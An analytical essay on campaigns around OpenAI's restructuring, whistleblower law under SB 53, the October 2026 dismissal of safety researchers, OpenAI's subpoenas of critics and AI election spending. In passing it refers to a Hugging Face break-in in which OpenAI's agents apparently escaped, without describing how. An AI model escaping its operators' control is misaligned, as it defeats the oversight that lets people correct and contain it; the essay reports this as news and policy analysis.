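Two groups of advocates tried to influence the states' review of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. One was a coalition of California charities, later called EyesOnOpenAI. Its first letter to Attorney General Bonta, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), cites the health insurers that converted to for-profit companies in the 1990s and had to fund new foundations when they did. Two of the signatories, the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, were created by those conversions.

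On 9 April the coalition, which by then had about 60 members, filed a formal petition that obliged Bonta's office to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) asks for a forensic accounting of OpenAI's charitable assets, a court order halting the restructuring in the meantime, and the transfer of the assets to independent nonprofits. The coalition could have accepted a for-profit OpenAI on those terms. Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that it was "not opposed to any conversion".

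The other group cared mainly about who controlled the technology. Law professors, AI researchers, three Nobel laureates and ten former OpenAI employees signed Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to both attorneys general. Goldman (2025) reported it on 23 April in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. The signatories argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear development selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

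The signatories supported this with a 1991 Delaware decision, *Oberly v. Kirby*, which held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. On this reading, the states had to ask whether giving up control would help AGI turn out well, not only whether the price was fair. The signatories also cited Sam Altman's May 2023 statement to Congress that nonprofit control, profit caps and other safeguards kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and they asked the states to find out what had changed by September 2024.

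### What the campaigns asked for and what they got

After the settlement, Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the states' agreements. The table compares the campaigns' main demands with the result.

| Demand | Where they made it | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of the business | April letter | Partly met: the Foundation appoints directors and can block releases but no longer manages the company |
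| Mission ahead of profit | April and May letters | Partly met: only on safety and security |
| Power to remove the company's directors | May letter | Met, though shareholders can also remove some |
| A majority of independent directors | April letter | Met on paper: the PBC's board decides who is independent |
| A promise to stop competing and help a safer project | April letter | Partly met: the PBC adopts OpenAI's charter, but its certificate leaves the promise out |
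| Enough staff and money for the nonprofit's board | April letter | Partly met: no minimum |
| Profit caps | April letter | Not met |
| Nonprofit ownership of AGI | April letter | Not met |
| Removal of directors who compromised the board's decision | April letter | Not met |
| A full public accounting of the charity's assets | Petition | Not met |
| Transfer of the assets to independent charities | Petition | Not met |

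The campaigns did best where a concession cost investors little. Profit caps and nonprofit ownership of AGI would have cost them a lot, and both demands failed. The California coalition got neither of its main demands, although the nonprofit's stake grew. Coalition members still object to the Foundation's overlapping board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the charity and the company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

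The count of twenty concessions also overstates the gains, because some of them preserved what OpenAI already had. For example, the safety committee could already delay releases before the settlement. The final structure is much better for the mission than OpenAI's plan of December 2024, but weaker than the structure it replaced. Because OpenAI had first proposed ending nonprofit control altogether, a partial loss for the charity looked like a victory.

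Critics of the restructuring disagreed about the outcome. Obsolete quotes Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, who thought the outcome was better than he had expected because the nonprofit's directors still owe a duty that the states can enforce. Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. He valued control of the company alone at 20% to 40% of the PBC, before counting the profits above the old caps. Both judgements are defensible, since Markov was talking about governance and Mowshowitz mostly about money.

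### How much credit the letters deserve

The California coalition can't have prompted Bonta to start his investigation of OpenAI, although EyesOnOpenAI (2026) calls itself "one of the driving forces" behind it and says that it led OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in charge. In its January 2025 letter, the coalition thanked Bonta for his "current investigation". His office had written to OpenAI in December 2024, and Delaware had opened its review that October. Public Citizen has a better claim to having prompted Bonta's investigation, because it had sent him four letters by the time of the coalition's letter.

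OpenAI's reversal on 5 May came 26 days after the petition and 12 days after the open letter made the news. OpenAI credited civic leaders as well as the attorneys general. This is useful evidence that civic leaders influenced the decision, but OpenAI had reason to be generous with credit because it wanted the goodwill of local charities. It also had no reason to credit Musk, whose lawsuit was adding to the pressure.

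The next exchange is better evidence. On 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote to the states again. Press reports had left it unclear whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors, and the signatories asked for it to have that power. Three days later, OpenAI told Bonta that the nonprofit would be able to remove directors "at any time, for any reason". The concession came so quickly that it had probably been settled before the letter was sent.

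The signatories also wanted the PBC's certificate to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests. OpenAI wasn't offering this on 15 May, when it still said directors would balance three interests, as a PBC's directors ordinarily do. By October the certificate required directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, a narrower version of what the campaign had proposed. The states' lawyers could have had the same idea without help, since OpenAI's old operating agreement already put the mission first. But the campaign had given them a legal argument and a specific remedy five months before the settlement, and they probably used at least some of that work.

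Political support probably also mattered. Both attorneys general are elected, and Obsolete came to describe the restructuring as more a political question than a legal one. OpenAI could point to jobs and tax revenue, while a coalition of unions, community groups and large foundations gave Bonta a reason to worry about approving the plan too easily. The letters probably improved the terms of a settlement that the states were going to negotiate anyway.

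The campaigners kept going after OpenAI reversed its plan. In July 2025, two coalition leaders argued in CalMatters' *Why California's attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI* that OpenAI was weakening the nonprofit by paying for acquisitions with its own stock. Since the settlement, they have been looking for evidence to reopen it. ArcaMax reported that when Cerebras's filing to go public disclosed that OpenAI's leaders held shares in it, the coalition wrote to Bonta, identifying the section of California's corporations code it thought this had triggered.

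In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI did the same with evidence from Musk's trial, asking Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI lists its shares. This is a good use of a failed lawsuit, because Bonta isn't bound by the deadline that applied to Musk. That July his office confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was investigating OpenAI, but he has not publicly reopened the agreement.

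### Former and current employees

Two days after the coalition filed its petition, 12 former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's case. Drawing on their experience at the company, they wrote that nonprofit control had been critical to attracting and keeping staff, and was a "fundamental safeguard" of the mission.

OpenAI quoted the brief in its letter to Bonta as proof that the 2019 structure had protected the mission. Using an opponent's evidence was clever but awkward, because until ten days earlier OpenAI had been planning to remove that safeguard.

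Former employees can speak without fear of dismissal, but their knowledge goes out of date. By the time of the hospital model, someone who left OpenAI in 2024 would know the company's habits but nothing about that week's tests. Current employees know about the tests but could be dismissed for speaking about them.

Employees can reduce the risk to each person by acting together, because a company that can quietly dismiss one critic could hardly dismiss hundreds. On 28 July 2026, for example, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

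In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. The letter may have made that easier by showing them that many of their staff would approve. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the letter appeared, and that alone could explain the change of mood. The signatories also asked for government action, which let their employers agree without slowing down first. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and the board gave way within days, but nobody has organised a comparable threat to make a company more cautious.

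### What the law protects

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The hospital model's testers would qualify, but a salesperson who overheard them probably wouldn't. To be protected, an employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

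The hospital model might fall outside that definition. SB 53 treats a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if an AI model acts without meaningful human oversight and causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The testers fear that the model will help unskilled people attack hospitals, but those people would be directing it. A tester would be safer reporting that the company had ignored its own published safety framework, because ignoring it would violate SB 53 itself. A general California law also protects employees who report illegal conduct to the government.

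It also matters whom the tester tells:

| Person or body | Can they act within a week? | Does SB 53 cover the disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes | Yes, if the concern qualifies |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, it can halt the release | Unclear, because the committee belongs to the Foundation |
| California's attorney general | Possibly, by asking a court for an order | Yes, if the concern qualifies |
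| An outside safety evaluator | Only by giving advice | No |
| A journalist | Yes, by publishing | No |

Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month and pass reports to directors at least once a quarter. A developer could therefore comply with the rule even if a report about the hospital model reached the directors almost three months after the release.

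An employee who sues over retaliation has one strong advantage. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. No court seems to have issued a public ruling on these provisions yet.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later they replied in an open letter addressed to bodies that included the Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

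The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

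OpenAI said an investigation found that the fired safety team members "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company also sent staff an internal memo.

Both accounts could be partly true. People can break a confidentiality rule because they care about safety, and a company can have a good reason for the rule, especially when the information describes how its agents escaped. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for not publishing details about former employees. But it has not publicly said what they shared or which policy they broke, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was proportionate.

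The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outside evaluators, whoever is right. The researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. Employees who don't know which conversation with METR went too far are safest having fewer of them. SB 53 wouldn't reassure them much, since it doesn't list outside evaluators among the people they may tell. In the hospital case, a tester who wanted a second opinion from METR would now have a good reason to hesitate.

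OpenAI could limit the damage by telling staff exactly what they may share with evaluators. The Safety and Security Committee could also review the dismissals itself, because it depends on safety staff for information. It does not appear to have answered the letter publicly.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Outside critics can face pressure too. On the evening of 19 August 2025, a man arrived at Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma with legal papers from OpenAI. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that helped compile a 50-page report on OpenAI (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits as part of its litigation with Musk.

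According to Fortune (2025), Johnston wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him. He said OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring. A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, with a subpoena while he was at dinner with his wife. OpenAI wanted his communications with California legislators and former OpenAI employees, among others, according to AI Central's *OpenAI's Subpoena Drama*.

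Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had entered the dispute by supporting Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were backing its critics. He said that using a sheriff to serve papers was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, The Decoder reported. Encode denies that Musk funds it.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about funding, since Musk was suing it while running a competitor, and a group that takes sides in a lawsuit should expect questions about who pays for it. The breadth of the requests is much harder to justify, because a list of journalists would reveal very little about Musk's money. A judge also questioned their scope. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge in the same litigation ruled that OpenAI would have to wait to obtain more evidence even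 about Musk's own $97.4 billion bid.

The subpoenas also burdened the recipients far more than OpenAI. A company with hundreds of lawyers can easily send a long list of demands, but Johnston had no staff to answer one, and insurers then refused to cover his group. The subpoenas hurt OpenAI's reputation too. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so. The pressure didn't silence its main targets, and Calvin signed Not For Private Gain's assessment of the restructuring that November.

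### Money in elections

AI companies and their investors can also spend money on elections to try to influence who holds the offices that advocates write to. Much of this money goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future, which opposes most state regulation of AI, said it raised about $125 million in 2025. Its biggest backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta committed tens of millions of dollars to its own committees.

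On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. The donation was a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised, and Anthropic now earns $20 million in about four hours. The donation and Leading the Future's total both date from early in the election cycle, so they understate what each side spent by November.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Such spending can have an effect even if the target wins, because legislators considering similar bills now have to weigh the risk of facing millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Safety groups need enough money to convince those legislators that they can support one and still win elections. Election results are also a poor measure of the spending's effect because voters care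 about many things besides a candidate's record on AI.

### Whom the advocates answer to

The advocates are unelected, and many depend on a small number of donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, have paid for a large share of AI safety research and advocacy. Both were early investors in Anthropic. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a prominent safety group, in 2015. A campaign that hinders OpenAI helps Anthropic and xAI, even if neither company asked for it. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company's subpoenas were meant to expose such conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

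The California coalition has a different conflict of interest. It asked Bonta to move assets worth tens of billions of dollars from OpenAI's nonprofit to new, independent charities. The coalition's members are charities themselves, and some could reasonably hope for grants from the new ones.

Calvin replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe in an organisation of people who "actually care about this". Sincerity doesn't remove a conflict of interest, though. A better answer is that the advocates can't order anyone to do anything. Bonta and Jennings, who are elected, made the decisions in 2025 and could check a legal argument without knowing who had paid for it. OpenAI's lobbyists are unelected, like the advocates, and have a more direct financial interest in the result.

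That answer works well for public arguments about the law, but less well when advocates choose which company to investigate or ask officials to trust facts that nobody can check. Moskovitz's and Tallinn's investments are a good reason to ask whether the groups they fund examine Anthropic as closely as OpenAI. Safety groups could make that easier to judge by voluntarily publishing the names of their large donors and those donors' stakes in AI companies.
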